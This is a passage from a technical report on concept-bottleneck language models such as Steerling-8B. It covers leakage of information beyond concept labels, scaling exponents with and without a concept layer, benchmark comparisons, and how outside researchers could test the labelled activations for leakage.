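Two other results suggest a smaller loss of quality. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training had prepared the model for this by randomly dropping parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. Benchmarks with only a few possible answers may also miss a loss of quality that shows up when a model has to predict every token. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports that an earlier design with no residual had benchmark curves that almost overlapped with those of ordinary models.

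A method for saving memory may explain part of the difference. Madsen and colleagues construct all the unlabelled concept vectors from 256 shared ones, so û can vary in only 256 independent directions, compared with 2,304 for the smaller model's hidden state. When they gave every unlabelled concept its own unrestricted vector, the concepts' share of predictions rose from about 80% to 90%. A model without a residual might therefore lose less if its unlabelled concept vectors were less restricted, but that would let more unlabelled information through.

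The smaller model was not leak-free even without a residual. It had about three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one, included to carry what the labels missed. Its labelled activations were also continuous, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* points out that such values encode more than the probability that a concept is present.

Removing these channels as well would probably reduce the model's performance far more. In a fully leak-free layer, every context with the same labels must produce the same distribution of values. Suppose two tokens in a passage about cost have the same labels, but the text before one ends with "the" and the text before the other ends with "they". The output layer receives only the concept values, so it would have to give the same next-word probabilities in both cases, even though nouns should be more likely after "the" and verbs after "they".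 Such a model could therefore write good sentences only if its labels included grammar and much of the preceding wording.

The writer in the five-topic plan avoids this problem because it has access to its own earlier words. For the same reason, we can't tell from the Steerling experiment what we would lose by using a leak-free plan.

### The cost of the full design

Madsen and colleagues tested how the performance penalty from the concept layer changes with scale by training models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, and concluded that the layer imposes a small, fixed offset. Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the results with and without the layer as having the same slope, with a small constant gap.

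The fitted slopes are not quite the same. Each one shows how quickly validation loss falls as compute increases:

| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

As models grow, the loss falls faster in those with a concept layer. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, in which the fixed list of concepts takes up most of the parameters. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but 4% of Steerling-8B. The results are good evidence that the gap in loss between models with and without the layer did not grow over the range tested, but they don't establish that it stays constant at larger scales.

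The offset also comes from a design that keeps the residual, so the output layer still receives the full hidden state. The experiments therefore measure how much performance the model loses when concepts are added and it is trained to use them, but not how much it would lose if the layer were limited to its labels.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 6 points (roughly 10%) below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Those six models used about 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

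The gap was wider after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses on too little mathematics and code in its training data, and on masking too much of the text late in the main training run. Further training on a better mixture of data raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

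### Other language models with concept layers

Other concept-based language models have narrower purposes. Madsen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sun and colleagues that classified text using small sets of concepts, such as "world", "sport", "business" and "technology" for news. Guide Labs lists *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, also from 2025, among its team's earlier work. The model in that paper lets scientists control protein design through named concepts.

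No published work appears to measure, in bits, how much information any of these models leaks beyond its labels. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues measure how well the model detects concepts, how much its labelled and unlabelled parts overlap, how much the concepts contribute to predictions, and how well the concepts' vectors match their names. A model could do well on all four measures while its labelled activations still carried information beyond their labels.

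Outside researchers could look for such a leak, because Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software package for running the model, lets users extract the hidden state, the labelled part and the unlabelled part separately. They could use the classifier test described earlier to check whether the labelled part reveals more about an attribute, such as the gender of the person described, than the concept labels do. They would have to test the labelled part by itself, because the full sum contains the entire hidden state.
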